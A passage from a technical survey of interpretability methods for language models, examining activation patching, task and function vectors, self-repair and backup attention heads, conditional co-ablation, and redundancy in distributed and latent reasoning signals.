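Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether a model works out what an instruction requires before reading the query or only while processing it. If it does so beforehand, the result should be present at the last token of the instruction. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in three versions: a base model, one trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and one also trained on preferences between answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

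Their main tasks come in pairs that share the same queries. For example, one instruction asks for the comparative form of an adjective and the other for its antonym. The patching experiment had four steps:

1. Run the full prompt and save the state at the last token of the instruction, which is always a punctuation mark.
2. Replace the entire instruction with one filler token and run the query again.
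3. Repeat this run, but overwrite the filler token's state at one or two layers with the saved state.
4. Measure how much the reciprocal rank of the correct answer improves. This is 1 if the answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

The gains were concentrated in a few layers or pairs of layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the saved states "instruction vectors" and conclude that the last token stores enough information about the instruction.

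The gains are too small to support such a strong conclusion. On the four paired tasks, the best choice of layers for each model raised the reciprocal rank by 0.01 to 0.17, whereas moving an answer from far down the list to first place would add almost 1. On four harder tasks from BIG-bench, the largest gain in the post-trained 1-billion-parameter models was 0.01. The states carry some information about the instruction, but the model usually needs more than one or two of them to answer correctly.

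The result would have looked stronger in raw logits. In the base 1-billion-parameter model, patching raised the correct answer's logit by as much as 8.7 on an object-counting task, but the reciprocal rank did not improve, presumably because the patch also raised many other tokens' logits.

Part of the improvement may also have nothing to do with the instruction. In the 1-billion-parameter SFT model, patching layer 0 on the antonym task gained 0.13, almost as much as the 0.14 at layer 3. At layer 0, the full stop has had at most one attention sublayer in which to collect information from earlier words. The model may simply perform better with an ordinary full stop than with a filler token. A control could patch in the full stop from the comparative instruction, which takes the same queries. If that improved antonym answers just as much, the gain would not come from the antonym instruction.

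The experiment also removes every other route by design, because the patched run omits the instruction and the query tokens can get information about the task only from the filler position. In a normal prompt, the query tokens can attend to every word of the instruction. A test of necessity would keep the instruction and ablate its last token.

### Why one layer can understate a position

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found pairs of layers whose joint effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects, which they call superadditivity. The clearest example is a task that asks whether an animal can fly. In the base 1-billion-parameter model, patching layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17. Neither layer alone is among the ten best configurations, so each gained at most about 0.05, for a sum of at most about 0.1.

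The architecture suggests that this happens because query tokens can attend to the end of the instruction in many layers, and the state at that position differs in each. Patching only layer 8 leaves the query tokens attending to meaningless filler in all the layers below. Patching only layer 4 lets the state develop from there, but without its usual attention to the instruction's words, so by layer 8 it may differ from the state that later heads normally receive. Patching both layers corrects what the query tokens receive in both the early and the later layers.

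A sweep that tests one layer at a time can therefore miss a position that matters. On this task, a sweep with a threshold of 0.1 would discard the end of the instruction, even though two states there together gain 0.17. As with the keys and values in Bruijns and colleagues' networks, this surplus isn't evidence of a redundant route.

The measure can also produce a surplus. Moving the answer from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09 to the reciprocal rank, but moving it from rank 10 to first place adds 0.9. Two patches that each reduce the rank tenfold would therefore look superadditive even if they acted independently.

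The pattern also does not hold for every pair. In the 1-billion-parameter DPO model, patching layer 0 on the antonym task gained 0.10 and patching layer 3 gained 0.11, but patching both gained only 0.07.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that superadditivity is statistically significant for all models and tasks, but their tests are hard to interpret because some of the significant "pairs" are a single layer paired with itself. For example, layer 3 of the SFT model has a gain of 0.14 on the antonym task, so pairing it with itself would be superadditive only if 0.14 were at least 0.28. The individual gains are better evidence, and by that measure some pairs are superadditive and others are not.

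Patching the position at every layer, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes, would avoid guessing the right pair. The query tokens could then attend to the end of the instruction as they do in an ordinary prompt, and only the other instruction tokens would be missing.

### An instruction in an intact prompt

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, kept the whole prompt. One prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", asks for the value of one field, and ends by requesting a one-word answer. Changing the keyword in the question from "glyph" to "fruit" should change the answer from "sigma" to "orange". They copied the keyword's states from one version of the prompt to the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer flipped.

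In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, patching the keyword produced a high flip rate from the earliest layers up to an onset layer, after which the rate fell to nearly zero. The onset came at a similar depth in tasks that require two steps, such as looking up a value and returning its first letter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it, but its flip rate stayed below the keyword's peak.

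Here the signal seems to move from the keyword to the readout position, with some of it unaccounted for. In any layer, the two prompts can differ only at the keyword and the positions after it. If replacing the keyword no longer changes the answer and replacing the last token changes it only sometimes, the tokens in between, which include the request for a one-word answer, probably carry part of the signal. Pola and Balasubramanian did not patch these tokens, so the experiment can't show whether one of them is a collecting position.

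The flip rate at the last token is also too low to be possible if the sweep reached the top of the network, because replacing the readout position's state there has the same effect as changing the keyword. Perhaps the sweep stopped before the final state, or formatting tokens followed the patched token, so it was not the readout position.

The control replaced the states of tokens in the facts at the start of the prompt and produced no flips at any layer. This result adds little, because those tokens come before the keyword. Their states are the same in both prompts, so the control can only check that the code works.

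Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that layers above the onset don't read the keyword again, but they measured only that a new keyword can't override the old instruction at that stage. The original keyword might still supply the instruction if the other positions lost it, just as the newline might hold a spare copy of a rhyme. To test this, a researcher could put neutral states at all the positions after the keyword, in a layer just above the onset, and check whether the model still chose the right field. A failure would be hard to interpret because of the lost-query problem.

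### A full stop halfway through

Other punctuation marks may collect information too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a possible example without patching. They replaced each nonlinear step in the network with a linear map that gives the same result for that particular input. This splits the model's output into a sum over separate paths from the input tokens. To limit the number of paths, they followed only each head's strongest attention link at each position. They then counted the paths that, taken alone, would rank the correct answer among the top 100 tokens.

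The last token of the instruction had the most useful paths to the output on most tasks. If useful paths were distributed at random, the number per token should fall steadily through the prompt, because earlier tokens have more possible paths.

The exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Here the full stop after "fly" had more useful paths than the final one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that the first sentence is already a complete instruction. The heads active on paths from the full stop after "fly" also resembled those active on paths from the final full stop of another animal task, which asks for a typical colour.

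The patching results give this idea mixed support. If the earlier full stop gathers most of the signal, patching the final one should have little effect on this task. In the two post-trained 1-billion-parameter models, patching the final full stop gained less on this task (0.05 and 0.04) than on the other three paired tasks. In the base model, however, the gain on this task (0.17) was the highest of the four.

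A path count also can't show how the two full stops combine. The earlier one might hold a spare copy of the question, or the model might need the question from one and the required format from the other. Ablating each full stop separately, then both together, would distinguish these cases.

### The last token after a set of examples

A model can also infer a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow". As in the arithmetic experiments, the proposed collecting position is the last token of the prompt. This is also the readout position, so the open question is whether a single state in the middle layers already represents the task.

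Two methods extract such a state and insert it into a prompt without examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in 2023. A task vector is the whole state from one layer of a run with examples, and it replaces the state in the new run. Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. They selected attention heads that help recover the right answer when the examples are uninformative, averaged each head's output over many prompts, and added the averages together. The result is added to the existing state instead of replacing it. Both methods fit one formula, with $h$ for the existing state and $v$ for the vector:

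$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

For a task vector, $\alpha$ is 0. For a function vector, $\alpha$ is 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the two methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows how often a vector recovered more than a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

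| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the highest score from a search over settings for each model and task. Even so, task vectors recovered 90 percent of five-example accuracy in only about a third of cases. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

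A failure has several possible explanations. Later layers may normally take information directly from the examples, which would be another route. The model may need the last token's state from several layers, as with the end of an instruction in OLMo-2. Or the test may use the wrong layer, since an early state does not yet encode the task and a late one may already contain the answer to a different query. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers.

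The results also depend on the method. On average, post-trained models responded better than base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors. If failures occurred only because the last token lacked the information, the two methods should have agreed more closely.

Function vectors provide clearer evidence that the computation is spread over many heads. In Mistral-7B (version 0.3), the vector for capitals had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. As in Gaperon, this spread is compatible with a single-position bottleneck.

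Both methods remove the examples before testing the vector, so a success can't rule out a second route. A better test would keep the examples and replace the last token's state in the layer where the vector works best. The new state would come from a prompt with the same query but examples of a different task. If the model switched tasks, the original examples would not be enough to override the new state. Blocking the last token from attending to the examples in all higher layers of an otherwise intact run would then show whether the model normally needs to read the examples in those layers.

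### A vector assembled from the whole prompt

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, show how well an injected state can work even when the model would never produce it. They wanted to avoid processing a fixed instruction again for every query, so they compressed it into a single vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ran the instruction alone and saved the states at all its positions in layer 12. A small trained network, $M$, gave each state a weight, and the vector is the weighted sum:

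$$v = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^{(12)}, \qquad w_i = M\big(h_i^{(12)}\big)$$

They then gave the model a placeholder token followed by the query and overwrote the placeholder's state in layer 2 with $v$. They trained only the network, with the objective of making the model produce the right answer.

| Input | Accuracy, trained tasks with new prompts | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder only | 34.03% | 18.45% |
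| Placeholder with the vector | 85.35% | 63.01% |
| Full instruction | 86.92% | 94.95% |

The vector recovered 97 percent of the gap between no instruction and the full instruction on the eight kinds of task used in training, and 58 percent on three new kinds. The method also worked when each prompt was a different school science question. Given only the four answer options and the vector, the model chose correctly on 77 percent of the test questions.

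The 97 percent recovery shows that the model can use an instruction that arrives through one position, but it doesn't show whether any position collects the whole instruction in a normal run. The experimenters built the vector by combining information from every position. They also moved it from layer 12 to layer 2, although information never travels back to an earlier layer in a normal run. The recovery would be strong evidence that a single position was sufficient if the vector had come from that position alone in a normal run.

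Keywords and names received high weights, while words such as "the" received low ones, so much of the useful content in layer 12 may still be spread across the words that introduced it. A comparison with a vector taken only from the instruction's last token would test this, provided that the weight and injection layer were also tuned for that vector.

The best layer for steering varies between studies. *Weight Patching* (2026) injected task vectors into Llama-3.2-3B-Base and measured how much of the accuracy gap between this model and its instruction-tuned version the vectors closed. On all six types of instruction tested, the vectors worked best in the middle to late layers, whereas Ardoin and colleagues got their best results from an early layer. The models and vectors differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the best layer for steering is where the model normally stores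 the instruction.

Training can also add information that the prompt doesn't contain. On the prompts used for training, the compressed vector scored 89.23 percent and the full instruction 85.75 percent, apparently because the weighting network had learned to steer the model towards correct answers more effectively than the instruction did.

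## Backup routes that act only after damage

When one part of a model is ablated, later components sometimes make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. A backup component has little effect in the intact model but takes over when the main one is ablated. If a suspected bottleneck has such a backup at another position, tests on the intact model may show only one route. Researchers have studied backups mainly among attention heads, and their methods need some changes to work for positions.

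### Eleven heads that write one name

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to pick "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, early heads detect that "John" is repeated, and another group of heads carries this information to the last position, where it steers the three name mover heads towards "Mary".

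On prompts of this kind, Gong and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 2.57 in favour of the correct name. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. The removal caused eight backup name movers, which also attend from the last position to "Mary", to write the name more strongly.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
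| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The earlier ratio of 1.9 comes from the last row. If we treat each group as one unit, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72, which fits the OR pattern.

But the eight backups account for only part of the recovery. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads directly shifts the output towards the right name and away from the wrong one.

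| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.1 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.2 |

When the name movers are removed, the other 133 heads compensate for about as much of the loss as the backup heads do. In the intact model, these 133 heads work against the right name on balance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this change. Some heads lower the score of a name that earlier components have already predicted, and they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. The name movers also make backup heads attend less to the name, so the backup heads attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

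Even without all eleven heads, about half of the original logit difference remains, so other components can also supply the name.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, so backups can form without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards spare capacity and is one possible reason for backups. When the researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours.

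These studies covered narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed general text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit, not counting any effect through later components. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in this direct effect. If removing a head eliminates a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

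For many heads in later layers, the model made up for some of the loss when the head was removed, but this self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted a token better without the head. Part of the repair came from a small number of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts. These neurons normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

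### What normalisation contributes

Some self-repair needs no later head or MLP. Before the unembedding step, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing the head shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the logits that remain. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

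$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and $s/s'$ is 1.02. The two terms are then 0.30 and −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2 percent change in scale has repaired more than half of the loss.

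Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 percent of self-repair. The amount depends on what replaces the head's output. They tested one head in the model Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Replacing its output with zeros reduced the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text reduced the factor on 91 percent.

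This kind of repair isn't a second route, because rescaling adds no information about the answer. It also changes a logit difference less than it changes a single logit. The same 2 percent would add only 0.05 to the difference of 2.57 in the indirect-object task.

### Scoring components before and after the damage

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, turns their comparison of a component's effect before and after a removal into a score. With $\delta z_u$ for the change in the logits from ablating candidate $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ for the change from ablating it once the set $S$ is gone, the score is

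$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the logit changes $v_i$, weighted by these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't affect the model's prediction, so it scores 0. A component with the same effect before and after the removal also scores 0, however important it is.

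Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. We can follow their construction with a vocabulary of two names. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is ablated, and let $b$ do the same for the backup. John's logit is always 0, and Mary's is

$$z_{\text{Mary}} = -2 + 4\,\big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]$$

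The irrelevant component has an activation of 1, like the backup, but doesn't appear in the formula. With everything intact, Mary leads by 2 and has a probability of 0.881.

| Candidate | Logit difference, candidate ablated | Logit difference, candidate and primary ablated | $\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$ | $\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
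| Irrelevant component | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value 1.68 is 0.881 × 0.119 × 4². In the intact model, ablating either candidate has no effect, so it doesn't distinguish them. A gradient doesn't either, because the backup's effect on Mary's logit is multiplied by $1-q$, which is 0. The two candidates can be distinguished only by removing the primary.

The primary route is just as hard to find by ablation, because removing it alone also leaves the logit difference at 2. To use the method, a researcher has to identify the primary route some other way, for example from what it writes directly to the logits.

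### How well the score finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads to find the backups. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Chance is 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal scored 0.758, because it also ranks heads highly if they were already important before it.

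Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight backups ranked among the top eight heads. Some of the other heads near the top may be backups that earlier work missed.

To test whether the score responded to damage in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on the logit difference and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, since holding its scale at the values from the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983.

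However, the backups were detectable in the intact model, without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, but these eight heads already attend to the name and contribute 0.57 to the logit difference.

The evidence from other models is weaker, because they have no documented set of backups to recover. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten heads that scored highest under conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the four induction heads with ten random heads. But a gradient method applied only to the intact models did about as well, with an average ratio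 of 6.9 compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. Measuring total damage also doesn't separate backups from heads that the model always needs.

A more direct check was to hold each head at its output from the intact model after the removal and measure how much performance fell. If the head's response to the removal had been repairing the behaviour, preventing that response should lower performance. Over twelve combinations of prompts and removed heads, the average rank correlation between this drop and the score was only 0.12.

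### Switches or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components are active all along, rather than "dormant backups" that switch on when the main component fails. It studies how four models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, carry slightly more than half of this judgement.

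They changed the core's value in steps. At $\lambda = 1$ it has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value from a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between. At each step, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its value with the one it takes on the matched statement. The results were close to a straight line:

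$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal and does so less as that signal weakens. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that acted as a switch would instead give a flat line and then a rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

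Gong and colleagues' data fit this view. When they reduced the name movers' outputs by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent, in nearly equal steps with no threshold. But self-repair may not be linear in general, because Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on only one task and can't exclude other smooth curves.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between answers. Deleting a signal also often reduces the residual stream's norm, while replacing it with its opposite may not.

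Counterweights can make a matched replacement misleading. Suppose a researcher replaces the core's value on a true statement with its value on a false one. The core now pushes towards "False", so a component that always opposes the core pushes towards "True". This component looks like a backup with the right answer, although it may have no other source of information. Setting the core to the midpoint, $\lambda = 0$, avoids this problem. The core then has the same value for both statements, so any remaining difference in the later component must come from another source. If a component's contribution disappears at the midpoint, it is not evidence of a second route.

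### Removing a circuit and searching again

A researcher can remove a whole circuit, rather than score components individually, and search what remains for another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using four models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Their prompts call for either a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" might continue with "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with "storm". They ranked the links between components and took the smallest top-ranked set that recovered at least 85 percent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

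After they removed these links, no circuit in the remaining network recovered more than 0.05 percent. They repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked links. The table compares the best circuit from that search with the result of ablating the 20 links and keeping everything else.

| Model | Recovery with 20 links ablated | Best circuit found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% |
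| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The second search therefore added little to the ablation. The largest circuit it could return was the whole remaining network, which had already failed. A smaller circuit could do better only by leaving out links that worked against the right answer.

Punzo and colleagues saw no sign of a strong, compact backup in the search, but they don't claim to have ruled out every kind of redundancy. A backup might appear only with a different objective or dataset, or it might need a much larger set of links.

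The choice of links also limits the result, because one of the most important links runs from the input embeddings to the first MLP. If several routes share that link, removing it disables all of them, including any backup. The removed links also carried states from the opposite prompt, which could have overridden a weaker route. A more informative search would remove only later links and replace their values with neutral ones.

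### From heads to positions

Conditional co-ablation could also test a suspected bottleneck at position $p$, though no study seems to have used it this way, so the following is a proposal. The researcher ablates $p$ and measures which other positions become more important. With $D$ for the fall in the logit difference, the score for another position $q$ is

$$G_q(p) = \big[D(\{p,q\}) - D(\{p\})\big] - D(\{q\})$$

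The interaction between positions $p$ and $q$ is how much more damage ablating $q$ does when $p$ is also ablated. Suppose a clean Colosseum prompt has a logit difference of 5. Ablating $p$ lowers it to 4, ablating $q$ leaves it at 5, and ablating both lowers it to −0.5. The damage from ablating $q$ grows from 0 to 4.5, so the interaction score is 4.5 and $q$ is a likely backup. If ablating another position lowers the difference by 0.5 whether or not $p$ is intact, that position's score is 0. Testing every other position in a ten-token prompt takes 20 runs per layer: one clean, one with only $p$ ablated, nine with one other position ablated, and nine with both $p$ and one other position ablated.

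The score is useful only if some of the behaviour survives the loss of $p$. In Gaperon-8B, ablating the ninth trigger token already removes the switch to French, so further ablations can't weaken it. The score is better suited to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, because the model still rhymes well when other positions can't attend to that newline.

A backup head comes after the main head and can change its output in response to the ablation, but two positions at the same layer can't affect each other there, so ablating $p$ doesn't change $q$'s state at that layer. A high score then means that later layers depend more on what $q$ already contained. To find a position that gathers new information in response to the ablation, the researcher would ablate $p$ at one layer and $q$ several layers later.

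Three controls would help to interpret a high score:

- Keep the attention weights of later layers at their values from the intact run. Ablating $p$ may shift attention to $q$, and this control shows whether the backup depends on that shift. It is the counterpart of freezing the normalisation scale.
- After ablating $p$, hold $q$ at its intact states in later layers. If the behaviour gets worse, the change at $q$ was helping to repair it.
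- Ablate other positions that do about as much damage as $p$. If $q$ gains just as much importance, it isn't a backup for $p$ in particular.

The closest experiments on positions damage the input instead of an internal state. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted some tokens of a prompt and restored clean states at different positions and layers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on number sequences, restoring a corrupted position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the last position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

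These results show that the effects of damage spread to other positions and then converge on the readout position. They don't show that any position took on a new role, because information from the corrupted tokens would spread in the same direction in an undamaged run. To show a new role, Garg and Beck would have needed to compare each position's importance with and without the damage, as conditional co-ablation does.

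### Whether a backup counts as a route

If the goal is to switch off a behaviour, a backup that acts only after ablation should count as a redundant route. Overwriting the state at $p$ causes the damage that activates the backup, so the behaviour could continue.

For someone who only monitors $p$, whether a backup matters depends on what it does in normal runs. Monitoring doesn't damage the model, so a dormant backup can't carry the behaviour past the monitor. But the indirect-object backups contribute to the model's answer even when it is intact, and self-repair varies between prompts. A backup with little effect on average might still carry the signal on a few inputs, which the monitor could miss.

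It is less clear whether an account of how the intact model works should include backups. Gong and colleagues argue that a circuit without them is incomplete because it fails to predict what happens when someone removes the main components. But ablation can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, so the apparent backup may only be a reaction to the replacement values. This seems unlikely for the indirect-object heads, because the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with averages, outputs from other prompts and random values instead of zeros.

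Self-repair alone does not establish a second route. Normalisation can enlarge what remains of a signal, and a component that opposed the signal can stop doing so, without either supplying the missing information. A backup counts as a redundant route around $p$ only if it carries information from the source to the output while $p$ holds a neutral state.

By this standard, the eight backup heads provide a redundant route around the name movers, but not around the positions the name movers use. Both groups read the name at "Mary" and write it at the last position, so replacing the state at "Mary" before either group reads it would affect both.

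## Signals spread over many positions and the strength of a null result

Patching tests give the clearest results when a signal passes through one or two positions. If a model spreads the signal over many positions, a sweep shows many small effects and no decisive one. A sweep can also look like this when different prompts use different routes, when the researcher averages over positions that don't correspond, or when the measure is too close to its maximum or minimum to show an effect.

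### Many small effects

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows and an unlabelled row, and predicts the missing label in a single pass. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave it a task in which each row has 50 random features and the label is the square of their sum. They corrupted the input by increasing ten of the features by 3 each.

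If a model computed this label exactly, adding 30 to the sum of the features would raise the label by 900 on average, because the features have a mean of zero. Restoring one of the ten features would leave a shift of 27, which raises the label by 729, so recovery would be 19 percent. Corrupting one feature in the clean input would raise the label by only 9, so mitigation would be 1 percent. No feature would look important in the ablation sweep, although the ten together account for the whole effect. Recovery exceeds mitigation here because the label depends on the square of the sum. The gap resembles redundancy, although no feature can replace another.

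In TabPFN, restoring any single block of features recovered almost nothing at any of the 18 layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires adding up all 50 features. That can't be the full explanation, because an exact calculation would recover 19 percent for each corrupted feature restored. The model also receives every feature twice, once in rescaled form, so restoring one block may leave a corrupted copy in another.

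Sweeps that ablate or restore one position at a time can both miss a route. Suppose three positions hold copies of a signal and later layers need any two of them. Ablating one copy leaves two, so the behaviour continues. Restoring one copy in a corrupted run isn't enough, so the behaviour stays absent. Only changing two positions together reveals the route. If later layers need any five of nine copies, even testing every group of up to four positions would show nothing. Ablating the copies cumulatively, in any order, would still remove the behaviour at the fifth copy.

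### One test sample or 64

Gupta and colleagues also patched TabPFN's feature attention at one token position at a time, on a simpler task with the label $a \cdot b + c$. With one test sample, the input had 265 positions. Patching the last position, which holds the label to be predicted, recovered 100 percent of the gap, and patching any other recovered almost nothing. They call this a sanity check, since the model reads its prediction from that position.

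With 64 test samples, the input had 328 positions and no position gave a valid recovery at any layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation can't be localised to one position under these conditions. However, their measure averages the output over all 64 samples. If each prediction depends on its own label position, patching one position can correct only one prediction in 64, or about 1.6 percent of the average. The test would then find no valid recovery even if every prediction had a perfect single-position bottleneck.

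They also call the 64-sample case "low-gap", meaning the clean and corrupted averages were too close together for recovery percentages to be reliable. They had a similar problem on the 50-feature task when they replaced features with random values instead of shifting them. Some predictions rose and others fell, which left an average gap of about −0.05. Dividing by such a small number produced large recovery percentages that changed with the random seed. Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap before any percentage, and score each prediction separately when the model makes several.

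Full recovery can also be uninformative. Replacing the states at all positions in one layer reproduces the clean run from that layer on, so it must give full recovery whether the model stores the information at one position or many. Gupta and colleagues recovered about 100 percent at every layer with this patch, and they take the result as a sign of a highly distributed representation.

### Several sources for one answer

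When a model writes out its reasoning (chain of thought), every written step adds positions that can hold the answer. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced the sources of the answer in Llama-2 7B, using puzzles with invented words. Given that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, the model should conclude that Max is bright.

Dutta and colleagues found that several attention heads, all in the upper half of the network, wrote the same answer word at the last position. The word came from the question, from worked examples earlier in the prompt, and from the reasoning the model had already generated. Steps that infer a new fact drew on the generated text, while steps that copy a fact drew mainly on the question. The researchers traced these paths using attention weights and the words that each head favours. They left all the paths switched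 on because they expected backups to compensate for any they removed. The study therefore shows that several paths are active at once, but not that any of them is sufficient alone.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did cut the links, in a transformer with three layers. This model generates six internal vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of written steps. It receives three numbers and must compute

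$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading the latent thoughts and the two markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. They then reopened one position at a time. Reopening any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy, so the intermediate result $s_2$ has at least four redundant routes to the answer.

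Restoring clean states after corrupting $x_2$ gave a different result. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80 percent and restoring the second about 70 percent in some layers, but restoring the later ones recovered nothing. The third and fourth thoughts can apparently supply $s_2$ when the answer position can read no other thought, but one clean copy doesn't override corrupted copies elsewhere. Restoring an early thought works better because the model computes the later thoughts from it, so this corrects them too. The third number, $x_3$, bypasses the latent thoughts and goes almost directly to the answer position, so the model needs both this route and one of the other four routes.

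Latent thoughts aren't always redundant in this way. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) studies another model of this type, in which the thoughts form a single chain. The model can rebuild all the later thoughts from one intact thought, but corrupting that thought breaks the chain.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied the long chains written by large reasoning models and measured the probability of the final answer after each step. It typically jumped to a stable, high value well before the end, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with negligible loss of performance. Ablating a late step may therefore have no effect simply because the answer was settled earlier, so a researcher should test steps both before and after the jump.

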